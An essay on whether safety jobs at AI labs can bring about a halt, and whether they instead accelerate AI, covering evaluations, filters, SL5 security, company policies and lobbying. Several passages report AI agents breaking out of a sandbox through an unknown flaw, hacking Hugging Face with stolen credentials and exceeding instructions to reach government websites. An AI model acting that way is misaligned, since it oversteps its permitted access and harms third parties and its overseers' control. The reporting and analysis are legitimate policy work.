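Test results have changed model releases. In 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would help people acquire biological weapons, so it released the model under stricter safeguards, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025). In 2026, because of Mythos's hacking ability, it limited the preview to selected defenders and later released Fable 5 to the public with filters. Anthropic still released stronger versions in September and November, so the results restricted access to its models but didn't stop it from building better ones.

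A company's response to an ambiguous result is a harder test of its intentions. The clearest recent case concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the company's internal measures didn't show AI causing a sustained doubling of the pace of development.

On 5 November METR published a study of the same question. It estimated that progress was about 1.9 times as fast as before, according to Mowshowitz, who gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report. If r is the overall speed-up, the part due to AI is

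s = 1 + 0.8 × (r − 1)

With r at 1.9, s is about 1.7, which is below 2. But if r is 3, s is 2.6, and if r is 1.3, s is only 1.2, so METR's evidence couldn't show whether AI had doubled the pace. Four days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and didn't treat the model as having crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Mowshowitz objected strongly to that decision.

Anthropic's August risk report also announced "updated" thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons, two months after the company had found the weapons judgment much less clear. The changes could have made the thresholds stricter or merely easier to apply. But a company that can change a threshold as its models approach it can always do that instead of stopping, so a halt would require a threshold the company can't change.

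Secrecy is another obstacle. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, and a pessimist should share it, but the redactions mean that no foreign government could check the finding for itself.

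Even so, METR's study changed some minds. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the *Timelines Update* forecasters, had given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. After the study, all of the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They were already worried about AI, so their reaction is weak evidence of how a sceptical minister would respond. But the study gave them evidence from inside a lab that they couldn't have produced themselves.

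### When tests become targets

Testers who build a good measure of hacking ability may help create the danger they are testing for, because the people who train models can use the measure to find out which training methods make models better at hacking.

Some indirect evidence supports this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Labs had "explicitly targeted" these subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can easily check the answers. But Epoch AI studied general measures of ability, so its finding doesn't show that any lab has trained a model to do well on a test for dangerous capabilities.

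How tempted a lab is to seek higher scores on these tests depends on the subject. Labs want models that can automate AI research, and would probably build their own measures of it if the safety testers didn't. Hacking ability is also worth money to companies that defend networks. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), credited Mythos 5 with "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world", so the ability that led Anthropic to restrict the model was also a selling point. Labs have much less reason to want higher scores on weapons design, although skill in biology generally is valuable to their customers.

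The way testers grade answers also affects how easily a test can be used to train a model. Training on a trial in which specialists spend days grading each plan would be slow and expensive. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 wanted more automated tests, because human graders may not keep up with new models. They have a point, but an automated test is much easier to train on, so whoever builds one should make sure that the people training the models can't use it.

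## Governing the company from inside and working on public policy

A worrying test result has no effect until someone with authority acts on it. Governance staff write the rules for how the company should respond and check that it follows them. Policy staff deal with governments, which could impose a halt whether or not the company wants one. These jobs are closer to the big decisions than security engineering is, but very few governance or policy staff make those decisions.

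### What each job can decide

Anthropic's program manager for the Responsible Scaling Policy can presumably delay a launch by refusing to confirm that the safeguards meet the company's standard. But the chief executive and another senior executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final judgment, and the board can change the standard. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of employees, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Executives can reject the recommendation, and a board committee can delay a release that they have approved.

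People who support a board or a trust have no vote either. They influence decisions by preparing briefings, which affect what the directors learn and when. Directors can't block a release they don't know about, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, has said that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

The staff who run an internal reporting channel take concerns from colleagues, protect their identities and decide who should investigate. They have no authority to stop a training run themselves, but they can warn someone who does. Such a channel might have helped OpenAI connect the warnings it missed before the Hugging Face attack. Employees could have passed those warnings on without defying the company, because OpenAI had good reason to want to prevent the attack.

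Policy staff draft the company's position on a bill, meet legislators and answer officials' questions, but executives approve the position. An employee who thinks the position is wrong can argue against it internally, but if that fails, they have to present it anyway or leave.

### What happens at each threshold

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could build safeguards for them. It has since weakened that promise several times. Critics point out that it dropped a commitment to plan for a pause, and another to define each new safety level before training models at the level below. Version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, went much further by dropping the promise not to train a model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic committed instead to publishing risk reports, safety goals, and recommendations for the whole industry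 that it doesn't promise to follow if other companies don't.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Someone who expects alignment to fail can reject part of this argument, because a careful company in the lead would end up building the same uncontrollable system. But one company's pause still gains little time unless others pause too.

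The last known version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, has two levels. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a set of "critical capability levels" for different dangers.

| Company and level | What triggers it | What the company says it will do | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | A model could give serious help with biological or chemical weapons, or automate AI research | Add safeguards and report on the risk; any delay is up to its leaders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
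| OpenAI, High | A model could make existing routes to severe harm easier | Put safeguards in place before release | Executives, with a board committee able to delay a release |
| OpenAI, Critical | A model could open new routes to severe harm | Stop development until it has worked out adequate safeguards | The same |
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a critical capability level | Make a written case before release that the risk is acceptable | Internal review councils |

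OpenAI's Critical level contains the clearest promise to stop, and the July attack came close to testing it. For cyberattacks, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The agents found an unknown flaw and used it to get onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials and other exploits. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts thought this might have reached the Critical level, but OpenAI had not confirmed it by the end of July. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model involved.

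The experts could be wrong, since one successful attack doesn't prove that a model could break into many hardened systems. But the company itself decides whether it has reached the point where it would have to stop. OpenAI did pause some training after the attack, but it chose whether to pause and for how long. In 2025 it had also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards.

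### When OpenAI's insiders objected

In 2023 OpenAI's directors had more formal power than any governance employee is likely to have. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, unless he came back. He returned within five days, and three directors who had voted to remove him, including Helen Toner, left the board.

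The episode is the best evidence that lab employees can overrule the people in charge, which they did to bring back the chief executive. It doesn't show how staff would react to a halt for safety, because the directors never said that a particular model was too dangerous. They explained very little at the time, and many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that Altman's removal put at risk.

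The safety researchers who resigned in spring 2024 achieved less. Public anger made OpenAI abandon its exit agreements. 80,000 Hours notes that these had even forbidden people to acknowledge that the agreements existed. Anthropic dropped similar clauses from its severance agreements after the criticism of OpenAI. But OpenAI didn't restore the superalignment team, and it kept building stronger models.

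Opponents of all lab jobs conclude that people have already tried to steer the labs from inside and failed because of the labs' incentives. A newcomer would have to get an influential position in a company committed to racing, avoid adopting its view, push it to act against its financial interests, and withstand the backlash long enough to make a difference. Many of the safety-minded people at OpenAI who were better placed to do this have left. Those who remain have limited goodwill and need some of it to keep their jobs. Even success at one company might not slow the field, because the most reckless lab sets the pace for everyone.

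This argument is persuasive about a company's overall direction. 80,000 Hours, which is more favorable to lab jobs, also says that wanting to change a company's culture or decisions shouldn't be a big reason for joining. It thinks complaints, whistleblowing and resignations often make no difference and can backfire, though employees who take problems seriously may help their colleagues do the same, especially at a small company.

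The argument is weaker against work that prepares a company to obey a halt that somebody else imposes. A lab needs to know which training runs it would stop, who would lose access to the models and how it would prove it had stopped. Executives might allow an employee to write such a plan because it would not restrict the company until a government acts. A lab with a plan could comply faster and would have less excuse to ask for more time.

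### Who controls Anthropic

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it gave its new shareholders almost no control. As Fortune explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. On almost all other matters, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. The seven co-founders hold that share through a company of their own.

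The founders keep this control until fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though an amendment could change it.

Shareholders therefore can't vote out Anthropic's leaders for accepting an expensive pause, and the leaders can't plausibly claim that a shareholder vote would have forced them to continue. But investors can sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it harder to raise money for chips and would reduce the wealth of employees, whose reaction decided the outcome at OpenAI. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens the personal motive to keep growing, although a founder with plans for the money may still want more of it.

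Nobody has shown that the trust would act against the founders. Before the listing, critics asked whether the directors it appoints could dismiss the chief executive, because a secret agreement with investors might limit their power. They also complained that one of those directors, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, had no visible record of concern about AI catastrophes. Someone who joins Anthropic to help its board should find out what the trustees get to see before a launch, and whether they have ever used their powers to change a decision.

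### Telling somebody outside

An employee who can't change a decision can report it. Opponents of lab jobs accept that this would be valuable at the right moment but doubt that a newcomer could do it. As the stakes rise, a lab worried about leaks will probably restrict its most important information to senior staff. Some of them already say in private that they would speak out if they saw an imminent danger, and a new employee is unlikely to see more than they do.

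They also think a whistleblower gets only one chance. Even if the law stops the company from firing someone who speaks out, managers can move that person off sensitive work. The employee therefore has to save the warning for when it will do the most good, and could easily wait too long.

There may also never be an obvious moment to act. AI may become uncontrollable gradually, and evidence that convinces a specialist may mean little to a minister. Opponents think the public evidence is already strong enough to justify stopping, so it is hard to guess what further evidence an official would need.

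Since January 2026, California's frontier AI act, SB 53, has forbidden labs to punish certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause for their belief, not proof. Under the law, the possible sources of catastrophe include a model's escape from its developer's control. Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

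SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. A capability tester or framework manager should qualify, while a researcher who trains models may have to rely on California's older protection for people who report lawbreaking. So someone who wants to be able to warn the authorities has a legal reason to prefer the jobs in this section.

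Whistleblower protection is less complete elsewhere. Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act. In the United States, the think tank IFP has asked Congress to require whistleblower protections and incident reporting at companies that automate AI research.

The Californian law helps most with the worry that an employee has only one chance to report, because they can use the anonymous channel first and go to the state later. It also lowers the standard of evidence. A report would reach an attentive office, since California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November after the Hugging Face hack, as Boone reported. But no law gives a junior employee access to secrets. The state is due to publish its first summary of reports in 2027, and until then outsiders can't tell whether anyone has used the protection.

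Some warnings don't require revealing confidential information. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that Jacob Coxon's posts about leaving Anthropic reached more than 100 million people overnight. The passages she quotes describe the race between the companies and the power of the technology, and reveal nothing confidential. The posts drew attention partly because two labs had just admitted that their models had broken into other people's computers.

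### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement asking the US government to back an international project to build the technical and political "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that the world may need the option to buy time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

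The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". He said they wanted to be able to pause later, with support from a third party.

The statement drew 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and the total later passed 1,300. The signatories included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta's chief scientist, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

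Signing took little courage when company leaders were so supportive. Anthropic had already said in June that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so its employees were repeating their employer's position. OpenAI, however, had argued for a different approach that same week and endorsed the statement less than two months later. Its staff may have helped change its position, but so may the discovery that its agents had attacked another company.

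John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, gave the best argument for the statement in his comment on it. He wrote that the statement helps create common knowledge that the labs may need to coordinate. If each lab's researchers privately favour slowing down but think the others don't, each lab keeps racing. A public list of names corrects that mistaken belief. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing arrangements for coordinating before the government got involved.

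On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and within nine hours Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had agreed with him. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) links these statements to public alarm and to elections that were 51 days away. Coxon had also resigned only days before the essay. It is impossible to say how much the July statement contributed to them.

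In his essay, Amodei made the most concrete promise, that Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This could help enforce a halt, since evaluators already working inside a lab would be well placed to notice if it broke the rules. But until the companies settle and publish the terms, this access remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled", as Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026).

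Amodei set out several agreements that governments could reach, from the easiest to the hardest. They could ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, test models before release, or limit how fast AI can improve itself. The hardest agreement would be to slow or pause AI progress overall. He also wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If that lead is six months, slowing down without China gains at most about six months. Someone who expects alignment to take decades therefore needs the hardest agreement, and needs China to join it.

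Governments have given them little encouragement. On 8 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause", because the Chinese wouldn't (Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Later that month the US and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The employees probably had little to do with this, since officials had been planning AI talks as a follow-up to a presidential summit in May.

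In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that people should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how that would work. The agreement wouldn't limit how capable anyone's models become.

The companies haven't stopped either. The Center for American Progress found that OpenAI and Anthropic had largely restarted the training they paused in the summer, and neither had adopted a formal pause. So the statement is good evidence that insiders can make a slowdown respectable to talk about, but weak evidence that they can cause one, and almost no evidence that they can do so when their employer objects.

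### What the companies lobbied for

By July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all called in writing for regulation of frontier AI, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. But the companies cause some of the delay, because they have often resisted particular bills while asking for regulation in general.

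In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. That summer Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Anthropic also endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before it became law. OpenAI had asked the state's governor to treat companies as complying with its rules if they had signed up to similar European or federal ones. Anthropic's support counts in its favour, but the law mostly requires large labs to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and Anthropic already had a framework. SB 53 doesn't let California stop a company from training or releasing a model.

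New York's RAISE Act was a harder test because the version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark, criticised the bill as too broad and said it could hurt smaller companies. Clark's critics replied that it applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the bill close to California's law, which does not ban such releases. Both Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support when she signed it in December.

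OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed more openly in 2026. Wired reported in April that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would protect developers from liability for disasters involving their models if they had published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it. Illinois has since adopted a different law, SB 315, which requires independent audits of frontier models.

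OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes most state regulation of AI. The group campaigned against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. The money was the Brockmans' own, but an OpenAI employee who argued for such laws would have been opposing a cause that the company's president was funding. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

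Anthropic's record on these bills is clearly better than OpenAI's. It is strongest on transparency and on keeping the states free to legislate. It is weaker on the one proposal that would have let a government block a release, which was the most important proposal for someone who wants a halt.

### Helping to write the employer's rules

Legislators need the companies' help because the companies know most about the models. A lawmaker who doesn't know how a lab tests whether its models could help someone make biological weapons will probably write a bad rule about those tests. But a company also has reasons to prefer rules that it already follows, that cost its rivals more, or that leave the important judgments to its own staff. A policy employee can write an honest and technically excellent proposal that serves the company in all these ways, and legislators may trust it more because the employee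 is sincerely worried.

Antitrust law makes the conflict especially awkward. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce can be breaking the law, so an agreement to slow down may need a government exemption. The same exemption could help a few large companies keep smaller ones out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's proposal for this reason, saying that a small group of companies with shared commercial interests shouldn't write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Gomez has commercial interests too, since Cohere would presumably have to follow rules its larger competitors wrote.

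David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that failing to do so would show that they wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit. This isn't quite fair, because a company can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still refuse to slow down alone and fall behind. But Sacks is right that a company gives up very little by asking for regulation.

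A better test of a policy job is whether the employer will support a rule that would let somebody else stop the company. Before accepting, an applicant could ask what the company said about the ban in the RAISE Act, and whether it would support giving outside evaluators a legal right to publish what they find. Timing also matters, because Illinois won't require its audits until January 2028, and the *Timelines Update* forecasts that AI will be able to replace a lab's human researchers before then.

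## Whether these jobs speed up AI development

Rules like the Illinois audits are more likely to come too late if AI development speeds up, and people in all four kinds of job may be helping to speed it up. Critics have long said this about safety research. Their standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, an alignment method that helped turn language models into products.

### The human-feedback example

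*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) defends Paul Christiano's work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He wanted to study harder alignment problems, such as how to train a model when people can't easily judge its answers, and thought somebody had to make the basic method work first. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which had about 100 million monthly users two months after its release.

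A model that does what people want is easier to sell. Sales attract investment, and the company spends the money on chips and researchers for the next model. In reply to Christiano, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI progress as $10 billion of extra investment, and that most of this effect was due to human feedback.

Christiano thought a model trained to imitate good written conversations would have done about as well as ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT impressed people because it was easy to use and they hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and that they would have noticed by the time GPT-4 came out anyway. Habryka's counterexample was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which behaved so badly that he called it "economically unviable". He believed Microsoft had trained it without human feedback, but he was relying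 on an outsider's guess.

The two men disagreed less about the size of the effect. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size might bring human-level AI one or two weeks closer, and that releasing ChatGPT had brought it one to four weeks closer. Habryka thought the $10 billion would do three to five times as much harm as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards building human-level AI. Christiano guessed that his own work had sped up the field by a few days, which is a lot for one person.

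Christiano's defence is much weaker for someone who expects alignment to fail. He admits that if his whole approach to alignment can't work, human feedback doesn't have most of its supposed benefits but still speeds up AI. The four kinds of job are different because some of their benefits don't depend on alignment. But they could still speed up AI in the same way, by removing something that limits a company's sales or its training of new models.

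### Filters bring in money sooner

Misuse prevention is the job most like the human-feedback example. Anthropic released Fable, its strongest model, to the public only once it trusted its filters, so the people who built the filters helped the company start earning money from the model. Filters don't make a model more capable, though, and customers often dislike them.

These jobs probably speed up research less than they speed up sales. A company can use a new model internally while keeping it from the public, so a late release doesn't necessarily delay the next model. Some of the money from those sales would otherwise have gone to another lab. 80,000 Hours points out that AI companies compete for limited chips, staff and investment, although one company's progress can also push the others to race.

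Filters also take up other people's time. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Holden Karnofsky, 2026) describes how much work Anthropic needed to make its models resist jailbreaks. Engineers had to build the filters into the company's products, keep them cheap and update them whenever the products changed. Others dealt with complaints, decided which customers could have exemptions, and checked that partners hosting the models used the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, and Karnofsky isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

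On balance, misuse prevention probably speeds a lab up slightly. A pessimist might be glad if it took people away from training the next model, but it probably took few, because most of this work concerns running a product.

### Testing can delay a release or stop training

In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about the model. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites.

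A delayed release costs a company money, but a pause in training directly delays stronger models. But both decisions followed worrying behaviour by models, so they are stronger support for jobs studying how models behave than for jobs measuring what they can do.

Capability tests seldom delay a release for long. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers who used to get weeks with a model now get only days. But the tests use more and more computing power, which a lab could otherwise use for training. Good tests of hacking are also becoming too expensive for some testers to build.

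A test that could halt a company's AI development also gives the company a reason to doubt the result. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause.

Testers can speed a lab up when a test becomes a training target, and also when they find tools or instructions that improve a model's performance, which the product team can then use. 80,000 Hours thinks improvements made after training usually contribute less to progress than building larger models. So the direct acceleration from most testing is probably small, except for tests of how well a model can do AI research.

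### What the strictest security would cost

Security that stops a major power from stealing a model would slow researchers down much more than security that only stops criminals, which needn't slow them much. According to *Implications of the AI security gap*, by a member of the testing nonprofit Apollo Research, researchers working under the stronger security would wait for approval before running many experiments. They might be unable to export large results, because the data could reveal something about the weights. They would have fewer colleagues to discuss their ideas with, and they couldn't freely use the newest model to speed up their own work.

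The draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues would also change how labs train models. Computers with access to the weights could run only tested and cryptographically signed code, and each protected group of computers would have to be in one building. Labs would have to use encrypted drives to move large amounts of data between buildings. They might therefore be unable to train one model across several sites, or might be able to combine the sites' work only once a day.

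In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) predicted that about 2,000 employees at the leading American lab would have access to its most important recent research secrets through 2026, and that tighter security would then cut the number to 200. The lab in his scenario can manage with so few people partly because AI does much of the research.

None of these sources measures the loss of research speed, but there are two informed guesses about the cost. Jeffrey Ladish's guess was that SL5 would take about a third of a company's budget. If research speed were proportional to the remaining budget, a year's work would take

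12 / (1 − 1/3) = 18 months

Spending a third less on research would probably slow it by less than a third, because companies would cut the least useful projects first. But the restrictions on researchers would slow research further.

Karnofsky's estimate is higher. In February 2026 Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years its models would be capable enough to need protection from states. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, "potentially for years", or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He opposed Anthropic doing this alone. He works there and is married to its president, so he has reasons to favour the company, but he was admitting that it couldn't meet a standard it had set itself.

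A lab that adopted SL5 today would therefore probably slow down a lot. *AI companies aren't planning to secure* argues that this is why no company plans to adopt it unless its competitors do too. Security engineers are trying to reduce the slowdown. Thiergart's group wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, and takes their need for speed into account. If the group succeeds, labs will be more likely to adopt SL5, but adopting it will slow them down less.

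The Apollo author thinks strict security may slow safety research even more than it slows other research, because safety researchers need broad access to the strongest models. This slowdown matters less to someone who has given up on alignment, but strict security could also make models harder to test for dangerous capabilities.

### How security could help a lab keep going

Good security can also bring in money. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wants governments to make AI companies more transparent so that customers and investors who care about safety can influence them. If many customers care about safety, security staff help the company win their business, and the company can spend the income on stronger models.

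Government support could matter more. The Apollo author advises labs to prepare to continue their most advanced work under very tight security if they don't want the government to shut it down. If the government closed every lab except the most secure one, the engineers who had secured that lab would have helped keep it open. Thiergart and colleagues would use SL5 mainly to protect a lab that is close to fully automating AI research, which is when many pessimists would most want it to stop.

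Ladish and Heim argued in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* that better security might also ease the pressure to race. In a recent case, security work slowed a lab more directly. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees away from making models stronger or running them more efficiently.

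This delay affects training itself, so it slows the company more than a late release would. But its length partly depends on the security team. Amodei may extend it if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). An engineer who does excellent work in December therefore makes training more likely to start on time. One engineer is unlikely to determine whether the delay is extended, though, and Amodei didn't say how much of it was for security and how much for alignment.

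### Governance and policy can push either way

Governance staff can slow a lab through its internal rules. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic is introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve later ones. Between June and November, the company released a new version of Mythos about every 11 weeks. At that rate, its researchers would spend nearly a fifth of their time without the newest model, but they would lose much less than a fifth of their progress because they would still have the previous version.

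Karnofsky's own job is an example of the opposite. He led the rewrite of Anthropic's scaling policy that removed its promise to pause, and he says he wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". Removing the promise made it easier for the company to continue. But he says the old policy always let Anthropic revise its commitments, so the promise might not have stopped anything. Even without the promise, Anthropic delayed its next model nine months later.

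Policy staff could have a much larger effect, because a law applies to every company. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei asked governments to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. But he also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). An employee who promotes these proposals slows AI development if governments would otherwise pass no law, but speeds it up if they would otherwise halt it.

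Even a law meant to control the pace might allow a lot of acceleration. IFP, which has proposed policies for automated AI research, notes that "paced" research could still improve AI much faster than today. Few governments seem close to ordering a halt, so a policy employee at a lab that supports binding limits probably slows AI slightly. At a lab that lobbies against them, the same job could speed up AI more than any filter.

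### If somebody else would do the job

Many people answer worries about acceleration by saying that the lab would simply hire someone else. Let G be the good that a job does, A the harm it does through acceleration, and r the share of the work that would happen without the applicant. The applicant's effect is then

(1 − r) × (G − A)

A large r reduces both the good and the harm a job does, but never makes a harmful job good. Someone who says that another engineer would build the filters anyway can't also take full credit for the attacks those filters stop.

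The result changes only if the applicant would do the job differently from the next person. For example, two testers might speed up a lab equally, but only one would insist on sending alarming results to the government. If that tester takes the job instead of the other, they do some good without adding any acceleration. But if a brilliant filter engineer gets a model released two months earlier than the runner-up would have, the engineer is responsible for those two months of acceleration.

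One of Christiano's readers argued that if other people would have developed human feedback anyway, his work on it had no effect. Christiano replied that in science and engineering, the main effect anyone has is to make things happen sooner. He was defending the good his work did, but his reply applies to the harm too.

80,000 Hours argues that high salaries and fast hiring suggest labs are short of talented people, so someone who joins adds to the total work done. It also considers replaceability too hard to model to weigh heavily in the decision. Anthropic's pay suggests that security engineers are harder to replace than governance staff, though it may only show that the engineers could earn more elsewhere.

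### Whether slower progress now means faster progress later

Even a job that slows a lab down may gain less time than it seems to. 80,000 Hours warns that the supply of chips can keep growing while other progress is slow. Once researchers catch up, they can use all those chips at once, and AI may improve suddenly. That would leave less time to study models that resemble the dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous.

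Christiano expected effects like this to cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI by avoiding human feedback. If a delay lasts d days and faster progress later wins back a share c of it, the lasting delay is

(1 − c) × d

With c at 80%, a six-week delay gains only about eight days.

Much of this argument doesn't hold if alignment fails. Christiano wants a gradual approach because he expects most useful safety research to happen on systems that are close to dangerous. If alignment is impossible, more time with those systems won't produce a way to align them. If it is possible but won't be solved in time, the extra research might help, though a pessimist doesn't expect it to help enough.

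The political part of the argument still holds. Governments react to what they can see, so a sudden jump in AI capabilities would give them less time to arrange a halt. A pessimist should therefore care most about the time between the first widespread alarm and the arrival of AI that nobody can control.

That is a reason to slow down now. Christiano was writing in 2023, before most governments were paying attention. By late 2026 AI agents had broken into other companies' computers, lab leaders were calling for a slower pace, and forecasters expected AI to be able to replace a lab's researchers in 2027. A delay now gives more time for a halt to happen. If the halt also limited chips, researchers would not have a growing stockpile to use later.

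80,000 Hours adds that OpenAI has used a version of this argument to defend developing and releasing AI quickly, so that society can adapt. But Altman was also pursuing large projects to expand the supply of computing power, which would make a later jump bigger. As 80,000 Hours says, this conflict casts doubt on his sincerity but doesn't refute the argument.

### Ranking the four kinds of job

80,000 Hours thinks risk-reducing jobs speed up AI development less than most lab jobs do. This is probably true of all four kinds, except for policy work at a lab that fights regulation. 80,000 Hours also thinks some of these jobs may slow AI development, and the delays at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that some do, though neither delay shows what one employee contributed. This ranking starts with the job likely to speed up AI development most.

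| Kind of job | Likely effect on the speed of AI | Confidence in its place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse prevention | Speeds it up slightly by making strong models easier to sell | Moderate |
| Governance and policy | Close to zero on average, but large in either direction at some companies | Low |
| Dangerous-capability assessment | Close to zero; may slow it when results are alarming | Low to moderate |
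| Weight security | Close to zero at SL3; slows it considerably if a lab adopts SL5 | Moderate |

Governance and policy jobs could belong at the top or the bottom of the table, depending on the employer. Testing ranks below them mainly because a test result seldom affects every company at once, whereas a law does. A tester who builds automated measures of AI research ability could easily do more to speed up AI than someone who works on filters.

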